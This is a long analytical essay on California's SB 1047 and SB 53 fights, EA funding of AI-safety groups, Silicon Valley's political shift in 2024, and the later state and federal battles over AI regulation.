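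CAIS had received a lot of EA money. Besides its $6.5 million from FTX, it got $5.16 million in general support from Open Philanthropy and another $1.4 million for fellowships and prizes. *Center for AI Safety* (2023), published by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, lists a further $4 million grant in April 2023. The last grant, $1.9 million, was an "exit grant" that Open Philanthropy (2023) expected to last about a year. So EA's largest funder had decided to stop supporting CAIS before the bill existed, but its money probably covered some of the group's costs during the campaign. All these grants went to the charity, not to its lobbying arm.

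The other two sponsors had different origins. Encode Justice began as a group of teenagers who wanted young people to have a say about AI. Economic Security California Action belongs to a progressive network that wanted the state to build a public computing cluster, a proposal that became part of the bill. A blogger sympathetic to EA joked on Astral Codex Ten that the organization "isn't part of our conspiracy." He also said that his ex-girlfriend had once explained AI risk to Wiener.

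In an essay quoted by From the New World, Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, claimed that CAIS and Hendrycks had "drafted the bill in all but name." Wiener described hundreds of conversations with companies, academics and other experts, and he had published an outline for comment in September 2023. Both accounts may be right, since a legislator can consult hundreds of people and still take most of the technical ideas from one group.

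Critics were therefore correct that people and money linked to EA had helped produce SB 1047. Oddly, the companies made little of this in public. The long letters that a16z and OpenAI sent to Wiener don't mention effective altruism. Commentators sympathetic to the companies made the connection instead. *From the New World* named Sam Bankman-Fried first among the billionaires behind the AI safety movement, which it defined as a "fusion of Effective Altruism and pre-existing political interests to control AI."

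### What the two sides argued

Meta had the most specific complaint. It gives away its Llama models, and anyone who downloads one can alter it. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* described the problem this created under an earlier version of the bill. Fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusal to help with tasks like bomb-making, and Meta can't stop strangers from doing it. If Meta were held responsible for altered copies, its only safe option might be to stop releasing the models. Meta called its obligations "unrealistic" and objected to a "mandate to meet standards that don't exist," according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

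Google warned that California would become one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). OpenAI (2024) supported the goal of safe frontier models but wanted the federal government to set the rules. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons threats are a matter of national security, and that "a patchwork of state laws" would slow companies down. It also predicted that engineers would leave California. Trade associations made a similar case for national rules in a letter published by CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies.

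The start-up incubator Y Combinator thought responsibility should lie with people who misuse AI, not the developers. In a letter signed by more than 130 founders, it also made the campaign's most famous claim, that the bill's penalty for perjury meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*).

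At that point the bill required developers to certify their safety assessments to the state under penalty of perjury, so an executive who lied in one could be prosecuted. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the jail claim a scare tactic, since perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath and a wrong prediction isn't a lie. On its website, a16z had described the danger more accurately, as jail for *misrepresenting* what a model could do. In its August letter, the firm added that executives would have to swear to things as vague as the "magnitude" of possible harms, and might fear prosecution for leaving out a remote danger. That was a fair complaint about the drafting, but it doesn't justify Y Combinator's claim. The final version had no perjury clause, and hardly any of the founders who signed the letter ran companies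 large enough for the bill to cover.

Some of a16z's other arguments were also weak. The bill's threshold of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations applied to fine-tuning, but a16z concluded that the bill would soon reach many start-ups because at least three existing models had used more than that in their original training. The $100 million threshold counted only the cost of computing for a single model, but the firm called it "largely meaningless," partly because many start-ups had raised more than that. Its objection that there were no agreed standards for an AI safety audit was stronger. It was right that the draft it was reading set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, though a later version added a $10 million minimum.

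Some of the field's most eminent scientists, however, supported the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that it required no license. Musk also supported it, though his company xAI competed in the same business.

Anthropic (2024) was more hesitant. It first offered to support the bill only if Wiener changed it. He then accepted many of its amendments but rejected many others. On 21 August it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs," though it wasn't certain. It thought companies like itself could manage the burden. It still worried about the powers of auditors and about injunctions before any harm had occurred, and it blamed some of the opposition on the backers' slowness to take collateral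 damage seriously.

### Newsom's veto

Both houses passed the bill comfortably, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. One of his main objections was that the bill selected models only by size and cost, which could give people a "false sense of security" because a small, specialized model might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). The other was that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

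Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe," and accepted that California might have to act alone. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state.

Astral Codex Ten argued that the first reason was unbelievable, because none of the bill's opponents had wanted Newsom to regulate *more* models. It suggested that he was returning favors to wealthy allies, above all the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help him survive a recall election in 2021. But the blog was relying on anonymous supporters of the bill who had just lost, and its author admitted that he didn't fully understand why Conway opposed it. Newsom may also have been cautious simply because he hoped to keep the industry in California. He is very unlikely to have been following public opinion, since Californians favored the bill by 62% to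 25% in a poll the blog cited, which used wording that supporters and opponents had agreed on.

### Four ways to lose money

The commercial explanation needs a way for the bill to have hurt investors whose companies were mostly exempt from it. There were four.

The most obvious threat was the cost of compliance, because a covered company would have had to pay for tests, auditors and lawyers. If these cost $5 million a year, they would add about 3% to the cost of a $150 million model, which a large laboratory would barely notice, but 12.5% to the costs of a start-up spending $40 million on fine-tuning. KQED reported that Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor, asked whether start-ups should be hiring lawyers and auditors "to guard against purely hypothetical risks."

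Liability was another possible cost. If a company had a 1% chance each year of carelessly enabling a disaster that cost it $500 million, its expected loss would be another $5 million a year. Wiener replied that the bill added little because victims could already sue AI developers under ordinary negligence law. a16z said that developers usually limit their liability through contracts with users, which is true, but those contracts don't bind other people whom a user injures. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, who told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech," thought it was what really frightened the companies.

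Liability also matters because it might lead Meta to stop releasing its models. Many start-ups keep their costs down by building on free models, and opponents of the bill argued that it would make developers less willing to release them, The Markup reported. A hypothetical fund might hold 100 companies, half of which each save $1 million a year by using Llama. If Meta stopped releasing its models, those companies would together lose $50 million a year, though the bill applied to none of them. They might lose less by switching to another open model. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that three of the six best open models already came from China, and he predicted that foreign models would pull ahead within a year if the bill passed.

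Finally, investors dislike uncertainty. If a fund saw a 5% chance that later laws, in California or elsewhere, would reach its companies and cut their value by a fifth, those companies would immediately be worth 1% less, a loss of $50 million on holdings of $5 billion. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* emphasized that no agency could lower the bill's dollar thresholds without a new act of the legislature. But investors feared new acts, since states often copy each other's laws.

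These amounts are invented, but they suggest that a16z had a real financial interest in defeating the bill and that the largest part of it was probably indirect. That makes the motive harder to identify, because losing free models would have hurt academics and hobbyists as well as a16z's portfolio, and anyone who believes open models are good for the world would oppose the bill for that reason alone.

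### Was the bill a gift to the big laboratories?

The critics, in turn, saw a commercial motive in the bill's supporters and accused them of regulatory capture, a charge Andreessen had made against AI's "bootleggers" in 2023. In its letter, a16z argued that big software companies have "armies of lawyers" and start-ups don't, so the rules would handicap newcomers "to the benefit of big tech." Fortune (2024) described a fight so bitter that Wiener compared the two sides to the Jets and the Sharks in *West Side Story*.

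Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents of SB 1047, with only Anthropic and Musk cautiously in favor. This is evidence against the idea that the large laboratories wanted the bill in order to hurt competitors. Google and OpenAI opposed it even though they had more reason than most to welcome it. Both already had safety frameworks much like those the bill would have required, as Anthropic pointed out, and both kept their best models closed, so a rule that discouraged Meta from giving its models away would have removed a free alternative.

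Anthropic looks more like a bootlegger, a company that backs regulation for commercial gain, but the changes it sought would have helped its competitors too. It had a safety framework as well, and it complained that some competitors did not. Yet it asked Wiener to weaken the bill by removing a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and by limiting what the state could do before any harm occurred. Bruce Yandle taught economists to look for bootleggers in the details of a rule, and this bill exempted every company that spent less than $100 million on a new model, whereas a laboratory trying to shut out newcomers would want them covered.

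The big laboratories' opposition doesn't fully refute the charge. OpenAI may have preferred to shape federal rules, and a company can fight one regulation while lobbying for another that suits it better. A law can also protect large companies even if none of them planned it. The start-up with the $40 million model would have carried a heavier burden, relative to its size, than Google. This was a16z's real argument in the letter, and it is stronger than the claim that large companies plotted to protect themselves.

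The claim of a plot persisted after the fight. In September 2026, Matthew Petti wrote in Reason that "would-be regulators," including some of the industry's own leaders, wanted to keep AI in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly."

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of both EA and the industry, attributed the big companies' behavior to opportunism. The companies had spent 2023 insisting they favored regulation, then fought a narrow bill "with all their might." Sam Altman had told the US Senate that regulation was "essential" fifteen months before OpenAI came out against SB 1047. OpenAI could answer that it had always asked for federal regulation, but the federal bills it endorsed in its letter mostly paid for research, education and a government safety institute, and would have cost it very little.

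### Opponents with little to gain

Some opponents of the bill had no investment portfolio to protect. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI submitted joint comments with the open-source company Hugging Face and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser (Mozilla, 2024). Mozilla later warned that the bill could seriously harm open-source software. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, objected in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers and would lead big companies to stop sharing their models. Lofgren represents part of Silicon Valley, so her position carried little political risk, but independent researchers such as Sayash Kapoor were making similar arguments.

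Ball is an even clearer case. He had called EA's influence over Wiener "toxic," yet after the veto he described the AI safety movement as "a long-term friend" of people who want technological progress and suggested that both sides work together on audits, whistleblower protection or transparency. If he had used EA as a pretext for defeating regulation, he would have had no reason to make that offer once the bill had failed.

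Other opponents had a financial stake that readers didn't always hear about. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor known as the "godmother of AI," published an influential op-ed against the bill. According to an article quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the op-ed did not mention that she had founded a start-up worth over a billion dollars with backing from a16z. She may well have opposed the bill even without the start-up.

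The amendments of 15 August are a better test than anyone's investments, because people who object to particular clauses should object less once those clauses are removed. Writing for the CAIS Action Fund, Calvin presented the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as a response to industry, academics and open-source developers. The amendments removed the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division, and replaced a vaguer standard that a16z had criticized with "reasonable care". Anthropic moved toward support. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged an improvement but still saw "substantial problems" with the basic design.

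Andreessen's firm had won several of the changes it wanted and still opposed the bill. This could mean that its detailed complaints were never the real ones. But the firm had also argued in the letter that the state should regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone, and no amendment could have met that more basic objection. Both a technological optimist and an investor whose companies develop AI would insist on that position.

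### When the rules got lighter

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts that Li helped lead for a better approach. The group published its final report in June 2025. Wiener used its work to shape a new bill, SB 53, which the California State Senate said would write into law promises that the large laboratories had already made. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

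SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and employees who raise concerns have some protection. The law has no shutdown requirement, and it dropped an earlier draft's requirement for outside audits from 2030. In the last round of amendments, the legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly. Under SB 1047, the laboratory with the $150 million model would have faced up to $15 million for a first violation, plus damages.

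Opposition shrank along with the regulatory burden. The state senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May, and the assembly approved the final bill 45–7 (California Legislature, 2025). Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called the new law a positive step. OpenAI kept asking Newsom for consistent national rules but did not campaign against SB 53 as it had against SB 1047. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, still opposed SB 53 at the committee stage, according to the California State Assembly. After Newsom signed the bill, a16z's head of government affairs said it had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups but complained that it still regulated how companies develop AI.

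This is roughly what we would expect if the companies were protecting their commercial interests, or if they honestly objected to a heavy-handed law. It fits less well with the idea that they opposed anything connected to EA. CAIS's lobbying arm was no longer a sponsor, but Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project, which was led by Nick Beckstead, the former head of the FTX Future Fund.

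New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. By then, a super PAC funded by a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had chosen Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the state assembly, as its first target when he ran for Congress.

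Hostility toward Anthropic also grew after the rules became lighter. David Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture about two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. SB 53's $1 million penalty can't explain that anger by itself. A more plausible commercial worry for investors was that dozens of states would each pass a slightly different law, and by late 2025 many investors were pressing for federal preemption.

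## Did the industry's move to the right in 2024 cause the turn?

When David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, he was working for a president he had helped to elect. In June 2024 he hosted a fundraiser for Donald Trump at his house in San Francisco. About 80 people attended, and one of Trump's representatives said it raised $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, more support for Trump is trickling in* (2024). Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Elon Musk announced their support for Trump the following month. Most effective altruists lean left, so anyone changing parties had an obvious reason to start seeing them as opponents. But this explains the turn only if enough influential people changed parties, and did so before they started attacking EA.

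### Few people, a lot of money

Workers at the big technology companies barely moved to the right. Fox Business' *Silicon Valley reportedly pouring money into Biden coffer* cited WIRED's count of donations by employees of six companies in the 2020 presidential race. Excluding Oracle, they gave $4.58 million to Joe Biden and $189,000 to Trump. For the same five companies in 2024, the figures in McLymore's (2024) *Workers at several large US tech companies overwhelmingly back Kamala Harris* add up to almost $6 million for Harris and about $330,000 for Trump. The comparison is rough, because the later figures include money from owners and relatives and stop in September. Semafor's *Elon Musk’s employees don’t share his politics* reported that workers at Musk's companies X, Tesla and SpaceX also gave overwhelmingly to Democrats.

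Venture capitalists moved a little more. They gave Democrats 70% of their donations in 2016 and 79% in 2020, according to figures quoted by WRAL TechWire. Axios' *Pro Rata* (2024) put the Democratic share at over 70% in 2024, so as a group they were roughly back to where they had been in 2016. Only the very richest donors switched parties on a large scale. Billionaires from technology and finance went from favoring Democrats by $186 million to favoring Republicans by $509 million, according to The Washington Post's *How billionaires took over American politics* (2025).

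| Donors | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft (presidential race) | 96% to Biden | 95% to Harris |
| Venture capitalists (all donations) | 79% to Democrats | Over 70% to Democrats |
| Technology and finance billionaires (all donations) | $186 million more to Democrats | $509 million more to Republicans |

Musk alone spent $294 million in 2024. If the $509 million includes his money, the other billionaires favored Republicans by about $215 million, which is still a swing of some $400 million in four years. But the Post counted finance and technology together, so part of the swing came from people like hedge fund managers who may have had no connection to Silicon Valley. The top 100 billionaire families across all industries also gave 70% of their political money to Republicans in 2024, according to Fortune (2026).

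Votes show the same gap between the industry's leaders and everyone else. Santa Clara County, which covers most of Silicon Valley, swung eight points toward Trump in 2024, the same as California as a whole, but still chose Harris by 68% to 28%. *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (Riccardi, 2025) quotes a former mayor of Mountain View who said the shift was "a handful of people who've gotten the attention."

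A few people moving to the right could still have been enough to turn the industry against effective altruism, since Andreessen, Sacks and Musk are among its most influential investors and founders. Politics could therefore have motivated the people who mattered most, even though the donation data rule out a mass move to the right.

### What founders believed when they were Democrats

*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports a survey of people who had founded or run technology companies. The researchers conducted it in February 2017, a month after Trump first took office. They contacted 4,245 people listed in Crunchbase, a database of the industry, and got 691 replies. They analyzed the 603 from US citizens and residents. Three-quarters of these people had supported Hillary Clinton, and 8.8% had supported Trump.

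On most subjects they were as liberal as that suggests. About 96% supported same-sex marriage, 82% wanted gun control, and 83% favored higher taxes on people making more than $1 million a year. Despite Silicon Valley's libertarian reputation, fewer than a quarter agreed with a description of libertarian philosophy.

Regulation was the big exception. About 82% of the founders thought it was too hard to fire workers. About 74% wanted labor unions to lose influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors. Asked to choose among four combinations of views about business and taxes, 60% of the founders chose the one in which the government taxes the wealthy to fund social programs but doesn't tightly regulate business, compared with 35% of Democratic donors and 21% of Republican donors. Another 19% of the founders wanted neither tight regulation nor redistribution, so nearly four in five opposed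 tight regulation at a time when three in four had just backed Clinton.

Broockman and his colleagues tested whether the founders were just protecting their own industry. They asked a randomly chosen half whether Uber could fairly raise fares when demand was high, and 93% said yes. They asked the other half whether florists could fairly charge more on a holiday, and 96% said yes, although most of the public said no. Founders were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating banks, health insurers and oil companies, by about the same margin as for drones, self-driving cars and internet data. Stanford computer science students, most of whom had no company to protect yet, were less supportive of regulation than Stanford biology students.

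Founders could easily be consistent about florists, because none of these questions involved giving up money. Only 16% of the people approached replied, and the survey covered founders, not investors, and didn't ask about the dangers of AI. Broockman and colleagues say that the industry's economic interests matter too. But the survey shows that hostility to regulation was common in the industry years before people spoke of a tech right. Regulation was the one subject on which the typical Democratic founder already held views similar to a Republican donor's, so founders could dislike the AI rules proposed by groups linked to EA without changing parties.

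In Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, one of the survey's authors wondered whether people like these would change the Democratic Party from within or leave it. By 2024, most had not noticeably done either. The Los Angeles Times found that only about 3% of Silicon Valley residents who had given to a Democratic nominee in 2016 or 2020 gave to Trump in the next cycle, though many of those residents work in other industries.

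### The reasons the movers gave

Andreessen and Horowitz explained their choice on their podcast in July 2024. They said they were acting for "little tech," meaning start-ups, and complained about the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency, its tax plans and its approach to AI.

Crypto was the most concrete complaint. Since FTX collapsed, the Securities and Exchange Commission had sued several exchanges, including Coinbase, in which a16z was a large investor. The firm could expect a Trump administration to drop those cases. By that summer, crypto companies and investors had supplied about half of all corporate donations in the presidential race, according to Newcomer's *Crypto, Antitrust and 'American Dynamism' on the Ballot*.

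The tax complaint concerned unrealized gains, the increase in value of something the owner hasn't sold. Biden proposed a minimum annual tax of 25% on the income of people worth more than $100 million, counting these gains as income. A founder worth $300 million with no income except a $100 million rise in the value of their shares would owe around $25 million without receiving any cash. Andreessen and Horowitz argued that this would kill start-ups and the venture firms that fund them.

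Their concern about cash was reasonable, but Biden's plan partly addressed it. The plan would have let people spread the payments over several years. Those whose wealth was mostly in private companies could have put off the tax on those shares until they sold them, in return for an extra charge. The plan also had almost no chance of passing Congress.

After the election, in December 2024, Andreessen gave the journalist Bari Weiss another reason that he and Horowitz had backed Trump: "absolutely horrifying" meetings with Biden officials that May. By his account, the officials said the government would let a few large companies develop AI under its control, told him not to bother funding AI start-ups, and were prepared to classify whole areas of mathematics, as the government had once done with nuclear physics. People who worked for Biden have disputed this.

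The administration's published policy doesn't fit well with Andreessen's story. In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting the open models that many start-ups depend on, and recommended monitoring for evidence of danger instead. That advice appeared after the endorsement, so Andreessen couldn't have relied on it in May, and officials may have spoken more freely in private. Still, his account is weak evidence of a plan to abolish AI start-ups, because only the participants witnessed the meeting and he described it seven months later, when his candidate had just won.

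Other investors had more ordinary grievances. Start-ups had become harder to sell at a profit because higher interest rates had almost closed the market for new share listings and the Federal Trade Commission under Lina Khan was challenging big acquisitions (Fortune, July 2024). More than 100 venture capitalists nonetheless signed a letter supporting Harris. Horowitz himself told his staff in October that he and his wife would donate to groups backing Harris, who was a friend.

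These complaints all concern regulation and money. Horowitz had already written in December 2023 that a16z would support candidates of either party who favored technology and oppose those who didn't. If he meant it, the endorsement of Trump and the campaign against AI safety rules had the same cause, and one need not have led to the other.

### How effective altruism became a Democratic cause

EA doesn't belong to a party, but its two best-known donors looked very partisan. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna pledged $20 million to help Clinton and other Democrats in 2016, and Moskovitz gave even more in 2020. Sam Bankman-Fried gave around $40 million in the 2022 midterms, mostly to Democrats and groups supporting them.

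Bankman-Fried's public donation record was misleading, though. After FTX collapsed, he said he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats but had hidden the Republican donations because he thought reporters would be hostile. Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, openly gave more than $20 million to Republicans, and prosecutors said that some of the executives' donations were really Bankman-Fried's. So he was probably trying to buy influence with both parties, but people on the right remember the donations to Democrats, which he made publicly.

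In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers in Washington. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped set up, was paying the salaries of fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw attention to remote catastrophes and to rules that suited the leading AI companies. Horizon denied steering its fellows' work.

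It is fair to worry about this arrangement, because a congressional office that gets a free expert has little reason to ask who chose them, and someone whose career began with a grant from Open Philanthropy will probably take that funder's concerns seriously. But technology companies were doing something very similar. That December, Politico found that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others were helping to pay for a different group of AI fellows in the Senate.

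Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold SB 1047 later used, and to report how they were protecting the model and what their safety tests had found. The order didn't require companies to get a license or give officials any new power to stop a release. Most of its many other sections dealt with subjects EA had little to do with, such as discrimination, privacy, workers' rights and visas for skilled immigrants.

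Politico traced part of the order to people with EA connections. It reported that the RAND Corporation, a large research organization, had helped with the reporting rules and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND said its funders didn't influence its advice. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House and had long been close to effective altruists, but as a former intelligence official he also had other reasons to worry about dangerous technology.

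An opponent of Biden could now see EA as part of the other side, with some justification. Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel Biden's executive order on AI, and Republicans accused it in their July 2024 platform of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The order's rules on reporting large training runs were hardly left-wing, but they came in the same document as rules on discrimination, so a Republican who hated the discrimination rules had little reason to defend the reporting rules.

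### Which came first

The political explanation fits the timing poorly. The accelerationists' mockery of EA, Andreessen's June 2023 essay and the anger over OpenAI that November all came before the endorsements of 2024. Andreessen and Horowitz also wrote to Biden in November 2023 objecting to parts of his executive order. Andreessen, who had supported Clinton in 2016, didn't endorse Trump until thirteen months after his essay.

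People may change their minds long before they publicly endorse a candidate. Noahpinion's *Understanding the new Tech Right* reports that a founder said as early as 2022 that the industry was drifting toward Trump. In October of that year, *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right* (Pardes and Burke, 2022) found that employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta were giving conservatives a larger share of their donations than in the previous two cycles. Sacks and Musk helped Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, launch his presidential campaign in May 2023. Sacks had therefore been backing Republicans for some time when he called for OpenAI's directors to go in November 2023, so his political shift could have come before his turn against effective altruism.

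Musk's case suggests otherwise. He announced in May 2022 that he would vote Republican, and three months later he recommended William MacAskill's book on longtermism. In 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause in AI training. He endorsed Trump in July 2024 and supported SB 1047 the next month. If moving right made people hostile to AI safety, Musk should have become hostile too, since he moved further right and spent more on politics than anyone else in the industry.

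Several of EA's harshest critics stayed with the Democrats. Vinod Khosla, who had blamed EA for the OpenAI crisis, held a fundraiser for Biden in May 2024 and argued publicly with Musk about Trump's character. Altman, another critic of EA, gave money to the Biden Victory Fund in the same election cycle, according to Fortune (2024). So neither man can have turned against EA because he had become a Republican.

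Politics therefore can't have started the turn, but it may well have increased and prolonged the hostility. An annoyed investor with a job in the White House can make policy instead of just writing angry posts, and voters who had never heard of EA now had a partisan reason to dislike it. It is hard to say how much difference this made, because the critics' commercial reasons for hostility were growing over the same months. State AI bills multiplied in 2025, and Anthropic became far richer and more powerful.

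### Democrats against the bill, Republicans for rules

Democrats split over SB 1047, so party loyalty doesn't explain what people thought about AI safety. A Democratic legislature passed the bill, but Zoe Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress asked Gavin Newsom to veto it. One of them was Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed." She wasn't following the tech right. Her critics pointed to her husband's investments in technology stocks, and to the fact that Scott Wiener, the bill's author, hoped to succeed her in Congress one day.

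Republicans were just as divided. In 2023, Josh Hawley, a conservative senator from Missouri, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing system for the most advanced AI models. Their proposal went further than SB 1047, which required no license. Steve Bannon, who advised Trump in his first term and now hosts a popular right-wing show, also wants AI regulated.

Their reasons have little to do with expected value. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former teacher and school counselor, was worried about children. "We don't beta-test on our kids," she told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Some evangelicals object that people are made in the image of God and nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's show, considers building AI one of the most blasphemous things anyone could do. Others worry about jobs, or about the power of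 technology companies that they believe censored conservatives.

These examples show that views on AI rules don't follow party lines. They are weaker evidence about attitudes to EA itself, because a populist can favor strict rules and still despise a network of philosophers and billionaires. People who joined the tech right also didn't adopt every Republican position. According to Woolf, Musk and Sacks disagreed with much of Trump's base over visas for skilled foreign workers, which technology companies rely on. Trump later raised the fee for a new visa to $100,000. The investors share the party's view of AI and crypto but not its view of immigration, so the alliance looks more like a bargain than a change in their political beliefs.

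### What the alliance did in office

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He had already picked Sacks as his adviser on both AI and cryptocurrency, two of the three subjects Andreessen and Horowitz had complained about. In the first few weeks, the investors got much of what they had asked for. Getting rid of state laws was harder because it required Congress.

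In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The clause had drawn little attention. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then one of Trump's best-known supporters in Congress, voted for the bill and said afterward that she would have opposed it if she had known about the clause.

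Opposition grew quickly once people knew about the clause. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders on behalf of 17 Republican governors who opposed the clause but liked the rest of the bill. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who strongly supported the ban, offered Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee a compromise that shortened it to five years and added some exemptions. After Bannon and others complained to her office, Blackburn backed out and proposed removing the clause. In the early hours of 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

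The opposition was less complete than that count suggests. By then everyone knew the ban had lost, and even Cruz voted to remove it. A vote a day earlier would have been much closer. But the ban failed because several Republican senators, including Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, were unwilling to accept it. Democrats were in the minority and couldn't have blocked the budget bill by themselves.

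The White House and its allies in Congress tried again in November to ban state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill. "There should not be a moratorium on states rights for AI," Greene wrote. In an interview for *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed Sacks, describing him as a representative of Big Tech with interests "fundamentally misaligned with the base." Congressional leaders left the ban out of the bill.

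By then, the industry's new super PAC was using EA as a campaign issue. Its spokesman, Josh Vlasto, told Weigel that Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, was a tool of the effective altruism movement. The remark is hard to read as a Republican attack on Democrats. Vlasto had once advised Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and Bores was running in a Democratic primary, where being called disloyal to Trump would have counted in his favor. Bores replied that the group seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman."

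On 11 December 2025 Trump tried to bypass Congress with an executive order. In it, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

In March 2026 the White House published a plan for light federal AI rules. Within days, conservative groups including the Heritage Foundation and the Family Policy Alliance launched a coalition to demand tougher ones. The coalition accused technology companies of seeking "legal amnesty" and planned to spend at least $10 million that year, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*. By August, American conservatives fell into three camps on AI, according to *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (Nicastro, 2026). The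 skeptics, who want more limits on the technology, included Ron DeSantis, whose presidential campaign Musk and Sacks had helped to launch three years earlier.

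## What did the charge of being "woke" add?

The investors around Trump couldn't dismiss conservatives who wanted limits on AI by calling them Democrats. They could, however, argue that the case for AI safety came from the left, whoever made it. The usual label was "woke," which began as Black American slang for being alert to racism and became the right's term for left-wing politics about race, gender and offensive speech. Critics who applied it to AI generally meant that people who talk about safety want to control what machines may say.

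### From content moderation to "woke AI"

Social-media companies employ "trust and safety" teams, which write the rules on what users may post and remove posts that break them. Much of their work concerns spam, fraud and child abuse, but many conservatives remember them for political decisions, such as the suspension of Trump's accounts after the Capitol riot of January 2021. Marc Andreessen had warned in his June 2023 essay that AI alignment would become political in the same way.

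The comparison is partly fair. Developers train a chatbot partly by having people or other models choose between its possible answers, then adjusting it to give more of the kind they preferred. This method can teach a model to refuse jokes about a politician as well as questions about growing anthrax. The people who write the guidelines for those choices have some influence over what hundreds of millions of people read, so anyone who distrusted Facebook's moderators has reason to ask who they are.

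Most of the safety work that EA donors fund, though, is meant to prevent harms such as a chatbot deceiving its developers or helping a criminal build a weapon. A chatbot could do either without ever offending anybody.

Critics who called AI "woke" gained an example in February 2024. When people asked Google's Gemini model for pictures of America's founders, popes or German soldiers of 1943, it often drew these figures as Black or Asian. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong.

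Effective altruism had almost nothing to do with this. Google was trying to correct image generators' known tendency to fall back on stereotypes, and many of the researchers who study such faults disliked EA. But the pictures were funny and easy to understand, and people on the right remembered them as a company putting its values ahead of the facts. In July 2025 Trump cited them in an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," which required agencies to buy only models that met standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. He signed it at the launch of his AI Action Plan, which Fortune (2025) described as a victory lap for the "accelerationists," led in Washington by David Sacks.

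### Sacks and Anthropic

The right hadn't always treated Anthropic as an enemy. When Dario Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, Steve Bannon and the activist Charlie Kirk passed the warning on to their audiences, according to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025). Kirk expected it to be a top issue in the 2028 election.

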